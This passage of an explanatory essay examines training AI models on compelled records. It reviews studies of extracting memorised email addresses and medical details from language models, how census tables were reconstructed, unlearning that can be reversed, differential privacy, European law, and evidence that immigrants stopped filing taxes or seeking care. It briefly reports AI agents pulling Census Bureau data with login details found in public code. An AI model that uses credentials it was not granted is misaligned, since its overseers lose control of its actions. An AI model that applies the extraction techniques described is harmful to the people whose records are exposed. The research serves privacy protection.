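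Zimmer (2026), in *Outlier and collapse*, connects the Enron emails to today's large models and asks why so many prominent training sets came from theft, scandal and fraud. Zimmer also compares Enron's downfall with "model collapse", in which models deteriorate after training on other models' text. The comparison is a metaphor and doesn't measure any harm, but the question about scandal is a good one. Ball (2025), a lawyer who worked on the Enron litigation, suggests part of an answer in *Still on Dial-Up*. Ball explains that Enron was bankrupt and had no business left to protect, and that the regulator was willing to publish. A healthy company would have fought much harder to keep its mailboxes private.

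### Getting the emails back out

An early experiment distinguished two ways a model might leak an address. It might continue a passage from its training data that contains the address, or supply the address when asked about a named person. The second is more dangerous because a stranger is more likely to know someone's name than the text that came before the address in somebody's inbox.

Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, tested both on GPT-Neo with 3,238 pairs of names and email addresses. They left out addresses at enron.com because most follow an easily guessed pattern of first name, dot, last name. When they gave the largest version the 200 tokens (words or word fragments) that came before an address in the training data, it completed 8.8% of the addresses correctly. Given only the person's name, it got 1.24% right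 with the best prompt and far fewer with most others.

Huang and colleagues checked whether even this 1.24% was guesswork by trying the same prompt on people whose addresses weren't in the training data. The model got 0.19% right, so it had memorised some of the addresses it was trained on. When the researchers also supplied the domain and five examples, it got 37% right, but a simple rule for guessing addresses got 47%. They concluded that the model memorises addresses but is poor at connecting them with their owners.

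Later work has challenged the memorisation half of that conclusion. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured how much of each address or phone number the prompt already revealed. If a prompt mentions Maria Lopez and the model produces marialopez followed by a common domain, it may have guessed the address from her name. Across 32 languages, nearly all the correct outputs came from prompts with hints like this. The models did about as well on addresses they had never seen when the prompts gave similar hints. On the Enron emails, GPT-J reproduced 333 addresses, under 1% of those tested, again mostly where the prompt contained strong clues.

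*On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) found leaks even without giving the models such clues. The researchers prompted seven models with email headers whose sender, recipient and subject were blank. They counted an address or phone number only if it appeared in the Enron part of the training data. GPT-J produced an average of 374 of these addresses from 5,000 blank headers. With blank headers and two other kinds of prompt, the researchers recovered 1,843 addresses and 1,091 phone numbers from the seven models.

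Makhlouf and colleagues acknowledge that some of these addresses may also be guesses based on a company's address format. How often each address appeared in the training data is better evidence of memorisation.

| Times the address appeared | Addresses in the data | Addresses recovered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,806 | 3 | 0.2% |
| 2–3 | 23,173 | 76 | 0.3% |
| 4–5 | 15,864 | 49 | 0.3% |
| 6–13 | 28,192 | 189 | 0.7% |
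| 14–49 | 13,232 | 335 | 2.5% |
| 50 or more | 4,422 | 1,191 | 26.9% |

Larger models also leaked more. In one family of models that differed only in size, one model was about nine times larger than another and produced about 40 times as many real addresses from blank headers.

These results are fairly reassuring about a tax return that appears once in a large training set, but less so about repeated text, such as testimony that lawyers quote in briefs and judges repeat in rulings, or a phone number that a prisoner reads out in every call. Removing duplicates before training would help, but repetition isn't the only factor. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that models rarely memorised some very frequent details in document headers, and that the amount memorised also depended on the language and the model's design.

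An agency would probably take an existing language model and train it further on its own files. This carries a higher risk because the agency's records would be the last thing the model learned from, rather than a tiny part of a huge collection. *PII-Scope* (2024) reports that after GPT-J was trained further on the Enron emails, several attacks recovered more than half of the email addresses they targeted, far more than they recovered from the original model.

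### Tests on patients' records

Medical models are harder to test because a good prediction can look like a leak. A model that suggests tuberculosis for a patient with a cough and weight loss may be inferring it from the symptoms, as a doctor would. If the patient has knee pain instead, the same suggestion may come from that patient's record in the training data.

Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, designed six tests to tell these cases apart and applied them to EHRMamba2, a model trained on a widely used set of de-identified hospital records. Like Foresight, EHRMamba2 continues a patient's history, written as a series of codes for diagnoses, medicines and test results. They removed direct mentions of a sensitive condition from part of a real patient's record, gave that part to the model, and counted how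 often it added the condition.

Given only a patient's age, the model flagged nobody as having a sensitive condition. Given the first 50 codes in a patient's file, it flagged 202 patients for mental illness and was correct for 72% of them, though it missed most of the patients who had such a diagnosis. Someone who already has 50 codes from a patient's file knows a great deal about that patient, but could still learn something from the model that the patient had kept private.

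One of the more worrying cases was a 48-year-old who had arrived at the emergency department with a history of falls. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its simulated histories, on very little evidence. For cases like this, Tonekaboni and colleagues changed the patient's age and ran the model again. The model may have recognised the individual if a small change in age makes the prediction disappear, but it has more likely learned a general pattern if the prediction changes gradually as the age shifts by decades. In the examples they describe in detail, predictions stayed similar for people of similar ages, which points to general patterns.

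Another test found no significant sign that an outsider could tell whether a given patient's record had been used in training. The researchers still want extra checks for people with rare diagnoses and for patients over 85, who are easier to identify if anything leaks.

This is reassuring about one model, but it doesn't settle the question for larger ones. The tests were possible only because researchers had access to the hospital records. Foresight was trained on records from far more people, and its secure environment limits both who can attack it and who can check it.

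### What the census tables gave away

Statistics offices have long assumed that tables are safer than individual records. The US Census Bureau acted on this assumption in 2010. It published tables for individual blocks, some with a single resident, but released individual records only as a sample and only for areas with at least 100,000 people. Staff had swapped some households between locations before making the tables.

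Overlapping tables can reveal individual records. Suppose one table shows that a block has two residents, a man in his early thirties and a woman in her late sixties. A second shows that one resident is Asian and the other white. A third, which counts only Asian residents by sex and age, shows one woman in her late sixties. Anyone with all three tables can work out that the woman is Asian and the man is white, and so write out both records in full.

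Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, used software to do this for the whole country. Many of them worked or had worked at the bureau. They used only 34 of the bureau's 180 sets of tables. In 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, their reconstructions of every resident's sex, age group, race and ethnicity exactly matched the bureau's confidential file of swapped records. They could also verify from the published tables alone that these reconstructions were right.

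The reconstructed records have no names, so to identify anyone an attacker would need another list of names, addresses, sexes and ages. The most exposed people were those whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common one on their block, because a guess based on their neighbours would be wrong. An attacker could infer the actual census answers of 3.4 million such people in perfectly reconstructed blocks with 95% accuracy.

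The statistician Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, had criticised an earlier claim that the bureau's researchers could reidentify 179 million people. He argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that each could attach a name to a different record. This objection is serious wherever several reconstructions are possible, but much weaker for the 97 million people in blocks where Abowd's team showed that the tables allow only one.

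People had to answer the census by law and were promised that nobody could identify them from the published results. Many of these inferences would still do little harm, because people often know their neighbours' race. But a trained model is also a kind of summary, and the census case shows that a summary can expose people's answers even if it contains no individual rows.

Published tables also stay exposed to methods people invent later. *Former Biden official* (Castillo, November 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents pulled Census Bureau data after finding login details in public code. The government says the data were already public. Castillo, who used to work in the department that includes the bureau, worries more about what future systems could deduce by combining such data with voter files and property records.

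### Differential privacy in numbers

For the 2020 census, the US Census Bureau switched to differential privacy, which adds random noise so that changing one record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely. That factor is about 2.7 for ε = 1 and 2,981 for ε = 8.

Suppose an attacker knows everyone else's records and thinks there is a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, that the translator reported a serious illness. With ε = 1, seeing the published result can raise those odds to at most 2.7 to 99, a probability of 2.7%. With ε = 8, the limit is 2,981 to 99, or 97%, though the attacker might learn much less in practice.

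The noise makes the published figures less accurate. For a simple count, a standard method adds an average error of 1/ε. With ε = 1, a count is off by about one person, which is trivial for a city but serious for a block with five residents. Each published figure also uses up part of the limit. If the bureau published 100 counts that all included the translator and wanted a total of ε = 1, each count could have an ε of only 0.01, and the average error in each would grow to 100 people.

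The bureau therefore had to compromise. It set ε at 17.14 for the 2020 population tables used to draw voting districts, which allows a factor of about 28 million and so guarantees almost nothing. But Abowd and colleagues found that the new system defeated their attack, and that the alternatives either failed to protect people or made the figures too inaccurate for drawing districts. They were partly assessing their own bureau's work, but their test showed how the system performed against a specific attack, which can't be determined from ε alone.

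Developers can train models in a similar way, by capping how far any one record can move the weights and then adding noise to the combined change. In the one-weight tax model, the translator's return had a slope of −200. A millionaire's return might have a slope of −300,000 and pull the weight much further. With a cap of 200, both returns have the same influence, which the added noise then hides.

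The noise makes the model learn less from unusual people. It may hide a pattern shared by only 15 patients with a rare disease, though not one shared by millions. This weakens one of the best arguments for using compelled records, that they include people whom volunteer datasets miss. The noise also reduces the model's general ability. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model trained from the start with ε = 2. Google detected no memorisation in its tests, but the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

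The protection also depends on what counts as one record. VaultGemma's limit applies to a single stretch of text. If ε = 1 for each email and someone's phone number appears in 50 emails, the limit for the phone number is e^50, which offers no protection. An agency that wants to protect people has to group everything about each person before training.

### Removing a record after training

Developers who plan ahead can reduce the computation needed to retrain a model without a particular record. If they split the data into 20 parts and train a separate small model on each, deleting one record requires retraining only one of the 20 models. The combined system may be less accurate because each model learns from less data.

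Other methods, known as unlearning, adjust the finished model. One approach reverses training to make the model less likely to produce the unwanted text. *DEPN* (2023) instead edited the parts of a small language model that contributed most to particular names, phone numbers and sentences from the Enron emails. The researchers reported less leakage with little loss of performance, but they already knew which details to look for, whereas an agency asked to remove one taxpayer's data may not know what the model has kept about her.

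Apparent forgetting can also be reversible. In *The Janus Interface* (2023), researchers trained a model on the Enron emails, then on general text until it seemed to have forgotten them. A little further training on known names and addresses restored the model's ability to produce others. In 2024, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that models retained about 21% of the knowledge they were meant to unlearn. The figure rose to 83% after the researchers compressed the models by storing each weight less precisely, a routine way to save memory. The unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding them undid much of it.

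*MUSE*, a 2024 comparison of eight unlearning methods, found that most reduced word-for-word copying, but only one avoided leaving strong signs of whether the removed text had been in the training data. Many of the methods also made the models worse at other tasks and handled repeated removal requests badly. Deletion can also affect people whose records remain. In experiments on image models, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues removed the records most vulnerable to attack and found that some previously safe records became vulnerable.

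Regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete the whole model. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer-protection law, required the photo app company Everalbum to destroy face recognition models it developed from users' pictures. A 2022 settlement required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete algorithms built with data it collected from children without their parents' permission.

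The FTC objected to how the companies had obtained or used the data, so it didn't need to show that these models leaked anything. Deleting the models took away what the companies had gained. These orders protected people who had used a commercial service. The FTC has no such power over federal agencies, so a taxpayer who objected to an IRS model would have to persuade a court or Congress. No order could recall GPT-J, which contains hundreds of Enron addresses, because anyone can download its weights.

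### Is a model itself personal data?

If a model counts as personal data, European law may let people demand access to what it contains about them or ask for its deletion. In *Algorithms that remember* (2018), Michael Veale, Reuben Binns and Lilian Edwards argued that a model can count as personal data when outsiders can extract training records from it or work out whose records it learned from. They compared such a model to a de-identified dataset that someone can still trace to people, which the law already treats as personal data. They also doubted that individual rights would be easy to use against a model.

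European regulators have disagreed about whether a language model stores personal data. In July 2024 Hamburg's data-protection authority argued that it doesn't, because its weights hold only statistical relations between fragments of words. That December the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, chose a case-by-case test. A model is anonymous only if the chance of getting training data about people out of it is insignificant, whether someone examines the weights or asks the model questions. The developer has to document this.

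Under that test, GPT-J would have trouble qualifying as anonymous, because prompting it with a blank email header is enough to get real people's addresses. EHRMamba2 would be more likely to qualify. The board's approach makes extraction experiments legally important, but a developer who tries only weak attacks may get a falsely reassuring result.

Later rulings haven't settled whether a model is personal data. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that whether coded data is personal can depend on whether the organisation holding it can identify the people. A model might then be personal data for a hospital that has the original files but not for a company that only has the weights. In copyright cases that November, a Munich court decided that song lyrics memorised by OpenAI's models were copies, while England's High Court found that an image generator's weights weren't a copy of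 the pictures it was trained on. Neither court decided what counts as personal data, but lawyers in privacy cases are likely to draw on both rulings.

### A model that leaks nothing

All these experiments measure whether someone can get training data out of a model. A low score can't show that the developer had permission to train on the data, and people may have a complaint about unauthorised use even if nobody ever extracts their records.

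A model can also harm people without memorizing their records. Geist (2026) argues in *Is Data De-Identification Dead?* that the main privacy risk from AI comes from what it infers rather than what it learned. Differential privacy doesn't prevent such inferences and isn't meant to. It limits what a model reveals about the translator as a result of her return being in the data, but not what the model can infer about her from other people's returns. An immigration agency could train a model on tax records with a very strict ε, confirm that it passes every extraction test, and use it to choose whom to investigate.

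This gap matters more because of the European board's opinion that data-protection law doesn't apply to the later use of an unlawfully trained model if the finished model is truly anonymous. Regulators can still punish the developer for the training. But a company that trained a model on tax returns it had no right to have could keep selling the model, as long as nobody could extract the returns from it.

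## Surveys and behaviour: how people respond to reuse

A model that leaks none of its training data could still do harm if people who hear about it stop filing tax returns, give false answers or stay away from doctors. Nissenbaum, Ploug and the judges who developed the implied undertaking have all predicted some version of this. Researchers have tested the prediction by asking people which uses of their records they accept, and by observing how people act when a government shares records or asks an alarming question. Little of this research is about AI training.

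### What people say

In a factorial vignette survey, people rate short scenarios whose details the researchers vary to measure how much each detail matters. In *Privacy of Public Data* (2017), Martin and Nissenbaum used this method to study how people feel about information in US public records, such as voter registration, marital status, criminal record and home ownership. They varied who received the information (such as a bank, an employer or a friend), whom it described, and whether it came from that person, the government or a data broker. In one scenario, for example, an employer might get someone's marital status from a broker.

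The ratings depended on these details as well as on the type of information, as contextual integrity predicts. So people don't regard a public record as free for anyone to use, even though the law often gives it little or no protection. That weakens AI companies' defence that the data they use is "publicly available", at least as an account of what people accept. But people might have rated training differently, because it is easier to object to an employer who looks up a named applicant than to a developer who trains on a million records.

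People also attach conditions to the reuse of data they volunteered. Gilbert, Vitak and Shilton ran a similar survey of American Facebook users in *Measuring Americans' Comfort With Research Uses of Their Social Media Data*. Respondents' comfort depended on the researcher's field, the type of content, the study's purpose and whether they knew about the data collection. The two surveys asked about different data and different uses, so comparing them can't show whether people mind reuse more when they had to provide the records.

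No published study appears to have directly compared how people respond to training on compelled data and on volunteered data. A vignette survey could do this fairly cheaply. Half the scenarios would take the translator's medical bill from her tax return and half from her chat, and each would state the developer, the purpose and whether she could opt out. The researchers would also have to vary the promise of confidentiality. Otherwise, if people objected more to using the tax return, the researchers couldn't tell whether the compulsion or the broken promise was the reason. The same survey could measure how far a public benefit or an opt-out offsets people's objections to a company's profit.

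Stated attitudes also predict behaviour imperfectly. *How public should public records be?* (Kelley, 2012) describes a mail survey of 134 adults in the Pacific Northwest about putting records of campaign donations and property sales online. The researchers concluded that easy access may make some people less willing to take part in public activities. This is a rare hint that reuse can deter people even without any threat of arrest, but the sample was small, and people who say they would stop donating may not do so.

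### Tax filing after the IRS shared addresses

The IRS gives taxpayer numbers to people who can't get a Social Security number, many of whom are in the country illegally. It used to assure them that it wouldn't share their data. In 2025 it gave ICE the addresses of about 47,000 taxpayers, and accountants soon noticed that clients weren't showing up.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Worried about exposure to ICE, more immigrants hold off filing taxes* (2026) describes a bilingual tax firm in Maryland that lost more than 550 regular clients, about 15% of its customers. Some had decided not to file, but others had left the area or been deported. Families in which neither parent has a Social Security number also had less reason to file, because they could no longer claim the child tax credit. Axios' *Mass. tax preparers brace for "chilling effect" among immigrants* (2026) reports that dozens of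 clients at a small Massachusetts nonprofit opted out after staff discussed the risks with them. The nonprofit is suing to stop the data sharing, so it has an interest in showing that the sharing does damage.

These accounts make it likely that some people stopped filing out of fear. They can't show how many did so nationally, and no national count of missing returns appears to be available. The much larger figures in news reports are projections. Fortune (2025) reports that the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, expected the IRS to lose $313 billion over ten years. The lab published that figure a day after the IRS and DHS signed their agreement, before taxpayers had time to react. The Conference Board's *Treasury and Homeland Security to Share Data on Undocumented Immigrants* notes that their response was uncertain, and the lab's estimates ranged from about $150 billion to $500 billion.

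The projected loss of $313 billion over ten years is about $31 billion a year. Unauthorised workers paid about $66 billion in federal taxes in fiscal year 2023, and roughly two-thirds of that was payroll tax, which employers normally deduct whether or not a worker files a return. If these workers stopped paying every other federal tax, the government would lose only about $22 billion a year at 2023 levels. A loss of $31 billion would therefore require many of them to leave the country or move to undeclared jobs, which is possible but a much bigger change than leaving a form blank.

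The next filing season may provide better evidence. Sweet (2026) reports in *A new Trump proposal would require tax filers to disclose citizenship status* that the IRS's draft form for 2026 requires every filer to state whether they are a citizen, a US national or an immigrant with permission to work. Lying on the form is a felony, so some people may stop filing. The Treasury hasn't said whether immigration agencies will see the answers. If the question stays on the form, researchers could compare filing before and after it appeared, though they would have to separate its effect from that of deportations.

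### Avoided medical care

In June 2025 the Trump administration gave DHS data on noncitizens enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. A formal agreement in July gave immigration officials access to the personal data of millions of enrollees, and its text became public only in January 2026, according to KFF's *Potential Implications of the New Medicaid Data Sharing Agreement*. Twenty-two states sued. WBHM's *Medicaid can share data with ICE* reports that after a court ruling in December 2025, Medicaid could still share the names and addresses of people in those states who were in the country unlawfully, and faced no limits on sharing data from the other 28.

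KFF, a health policy organisation, and the New York Times surveyed immigrants in autumn 2025 (KFF, 2025). Among those who were probably undocumented, 48% said they or a relative had avoided medical care since January because of immigration worries, compared with 14% of all immigrant adults. The share of probably undocumented immigrants who had avoided applying for help with food, housing or health care for fear of drawing attention to their status rose from 27% in 2023 to 46% in 2025.

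Fear of data sharing was probably part of the reason, since 78% of the likely undocumented group worried that health providers would pass information to immigration officials. But the survey asked about immigration worries in general, which include the fear of being arrested on the way to a clinic. Of all immigrants who had skipped or postponed care, 63% blamed cost or lack of insurance, compared with 19% who blamed immigration concerns.

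Hospital records can show how people behave without relying on what they say about themselves. Salhi, Rapaport and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in Emergency Department Visits Among Undocumented Patients*, counted visits to five Massachusetts hospitals in the 24 weeks before and after 21 January 2025. The day before, the government had ended a policy that restricted immigration enforcement at places such as hospitals. Hospitals don't record immigration status, so the researchers looked at patients with no recorded insurance or with a kind of emergency cover that undocumented people can get. Adult visits in this group fell from 16,666 to 14,799, or 11.2%, and children's visits fell by 13.4%. Total visits to the five hospitals hardly changed.

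Salhi and colleagues give a 95% range of 10.7% to 11.7% for the fall in adult visits, but this looks too narrow. Random variation in two counts of that size gives a range of about 9% to 13%, which still excludes zero. The cause of the fall is less certain. The researchers couldn't tell how many patients had moved away, and they compared autumn and winter with spring and early summer. Nearly all of the study period also came before the first Medicaid transfer or within weeks of it, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of data sharing. Changes in enrolment are also hard to attribute to data sharing. In October 2025 Wisconsin's emergency and prenatal programmes for immigrants had their lowest enrolment since the start of the pandemic, but Wisconsin Watch (2026) notes that enrolment had already fallen sharply after the state resumed eligibility checks in 2023.

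An earlier episode shows that people may keep using a service but avoid leaving a record. In 2018 the government announced that it might count more kinds of public benefits against people applying for permanent residence. *Self-Pay Emergency Department Visits by Undocumented Patients After 2018 Public Charge Announcement* found that patients who were probably undocumented visited emergency departments as often as before, but paid for more visits themselves instead of using Medicaid. The chance that Medicaid covered a visit fell by 1.8 percentage points, and about 1,755 visits shifted to self-pay. A model trained on Medicaid claims would have missed those visits. A use that frightens people can therefore weaken one of the best arguments for training on compelled or conditional disclosures, that they cover almost everyone.

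### Experiments with a citizenship question

Experiments can separate the effect of a question from other influences at the time. *Sensitive Questions, Spillover Effects, and Asking about Citizenship on the US Census* (2022), by Baum, Dietrich and colleagues, describes an experiment from 2018, when the Trump administration planned to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. The researchers gave 9,035 people an online survey modelled on the census form. A randomly chosen half had to say whether each member of their household was a citizen. The researchers then looked at the rest of the answers.

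| Respondents | Later questions skipped: without → with the citizenship question | Household members reported as Hispanic: without → with |
|---|---|---|
| All | 26.9% → 30.0% | 35.0% → 31.0% |
| Hispanic | 34.4% → 38.8% | 59.4% → 53.4% |
| Born in Mexico or Central America | 9.0% → 19.2% | 83.7% → 75.4% |
| Born in Puerto Rico or Cuba | 12.1% → 13.0% | 85.7% → 81.3% |
| Not Hispanic | 19.0% → 20.9% | 9.8% → 8.4% |

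The question more than doubled the share of later questions that people born in Mexico or Central America skipped. Chance could easily explain both changes among people born in Puerto Rico or Cuba, most of whom are citizens.

Baum and colleagues estimate that a real census with this question would have reported 6.1 million fewer Hispanic people (with a range of 5.8 to 6.4 million), about 12% of the Hispanic population in 2010. That range seems far too narrow, because the 4-point drop in the survey could plausibly have been anything from about 2 to 6 points. The researchers also counted blank answers as not Hispanic, so some of the drop comes from people who only skipped the ethnicity question. In a real census, officials could visit these households or fill the gaps from other records.

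The Census Bureau ran a randomised test of a citizenship question in 2019 and found very little effect overall. In areas where most residents were Latino, response rates with and without the question differed by 1.1 percent, according to MPR News' *Census Bureau finds Latinos, Asians sensitive to now-blocked citizenship question* (2019). The Supreme Court ruled against the question during the test, which may have changed how people reacted.

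An average can also hide a larger effect on a small group. Brown and Heggeness, in *Citizenship Question Effects on Household Survey Response*, linked addresses from the 2019 test to administrative data about the people living there. They compared households of white, non-Hispanic people born in the United States with households where at least one person probably lacked legal status. The citizenship question widened the gap in response rates between the two groups by more than 2 percentage points, Connecticut Public (2025) reports. Brown and Heggeness reused government records for this work, as did the researchers who found the racial disparity in tax audits.

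Baum and colleagues also told a random half of their respondents that the US Census Bureau would receive their answers. This test is closer to the question about training because the notice named a new recipient, as a notice about training might, and contained no threat. People who saw it skipped significantly more of the first four questions, but not significantly more of the later ones. The researchers warn that their predictions about the notice were hard to test with the survey they were able to run, so this is only weak evidence that a new recipient makes people less willing to answer.

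### Promises of confidentiality

Older experiments suggest that most people answer official surveys whatever they hear about confidentiality. In one that the National Research Council published in 1979, 1.8% of people refused to take part when interviewers promised that their answers would stay confidential for ever, and 2.8% refused when told that other agencies and the public might see them. A 1995 review of many such experiments by the survey researcher Eleanor Singer and her colleagues found that promises of confidentiality raised response rates slightly when the questions were sensitive, and otherwise made little difference. Singer had also found that an elaborate promise could make people less willing to answer, perhaps because it made them wonder what the danger was.

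If refusals rose by one percentage point across 150 million tax returns, that would affect 1.5 million returns. The people who refuse are also unlikely to be typical, and interviewers can count refusals more easily than false answers. Baum and colleagues cite research in which people answered more often and more truthfully when they were anonymous than when they were promised confidentiality. If that applied to tax returns, a promise to remove names before training might reassure people less than a promise never to collect names, but a tax office can't make the second promise.

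### The census and Japanese Americans

In 2000 the historians Margo Anderson and William Seltzer documented a large-scale breach of trust in the census. In 1942 the Census Bureau had given the army tables showing where people of Japanese ancestry lived, in some cities down to the block. The army used them to plan the forced removal of more than 100,000 people from the West Coast. The bureau's director apologised in 2000 for its part in the removal. In 2007 Anderson and Seltzer reported that the bureau had also handed over names. In August 1943 it gave the Treasury a list of 79 people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, about a week after being asked.

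The census tables named nobody, which makes them the closest historical parallel to a trained model that has memorised nothing. They still helped officials act against the people who had answered, because the army was interested in the whole group and didn't need to know who had said what. A model that predicts which neighbourhoods have many undocumented residents could help an agency in the same way.

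Nobody appears to have measured how these disclosures affected Japanese Americans' willingness to answer later censuses. The list of names is very unlikely to have caused a sudden drop in 1950, since the public didn't learn about it for more than sixty years. Similarly, if people don't protest soon after an agency trains a model on their records, they may simply not have heard about it. English GPs, for example, did not object to Foresight until its developers announced it.

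### Would training put people off?

In most of these cases, people feared that the government would use their records to find and deport them or someone they knew. Training a model on tax returns doesn't in itself get anyone deported. The citizenship experiment suggests that this difference matters, since the question increased skipping most among people born in Mexico or Central America, who probably had the most to fear. But it doesn't prove that citizens are indifferent, because the change in skipping among people born in Puerto Rico or Cuba could have been anywhere from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 7.

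Training could have a similar effect if people heard about it, believed it could hurt them or objected to it strongly, and could withhold something. Most employees can withhold little from the tax office, but the self-employed translator could leave out a client who pays in cash, or give up the deduction to keep her medical bill private. Patients can choose not to tell a doctor about drug use, and asylum applicants can leave out the parts of their story that frighten them most.

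The model's purpose should make a large difference to how people respond. A taxpayer who hides income has a reason to fear an audit model trained on returns, and a prisoner has a reason to speak carefully on the phone if recorded calls train software to detect crime. Few people have a comparable reason to fear a model that forecasts demand for school places or answers general questions. They might still resent it, especially if a company made money from it, but none of these studies shows that resentment alone makes people break the law by not filing.

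However, people respond to what they believe, and they may not distinguish training from other uses. ICE has said, according to Brookings, that it didn't use the addresses it received to deport anyone, yet accountants saw clients leave. A taxpayer who has read about the IRS and ICE, and then hears that the IRS is giving returns to an AI developer, could reasonably assume the returns will be used against people. Training even a harmless model might then reduce filing, and a denial from the agency might not help much.

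A tax agency that planned to train a model on tax returns could measure how people respond by introducing the training gradually. In the first year, it would train only on the returns of randomly chosen taxpayers and tell them so before they filed. It would tell some of them that the model would stay inside the agency to check returns, tell others that a company would use it in a commercial product, and offer some an opt-out. Everyone else would get the usual notice. The agency would then compare how many people in each group filed, what deductions they claimed and whether the income they reported matched what employers and banks had reported. The notices would have to be true, so the agency could lawfully test the commercial version in the United States only if Congress changed the tax secrecy law.

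If 90% of people normally file on time, the agency would need about 15,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall of one percentage point. It would need about 360,000 in each to detect a fall of 0.2 points, which would still mean hundreds of thousands fewer on-time returns nationally. It should also include many self-employed people and recent immigrants, since an average over all taxpayers could hide a large response among either.

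A chatbot company could run the same experiment on its users and count how many left or stopped typing in personal details. If fewer taxpayers than chatbot users withdrew, that wouldn't show that taxpayers minded the reuse less, because only taxpayers would face a penalty for withdrawing.
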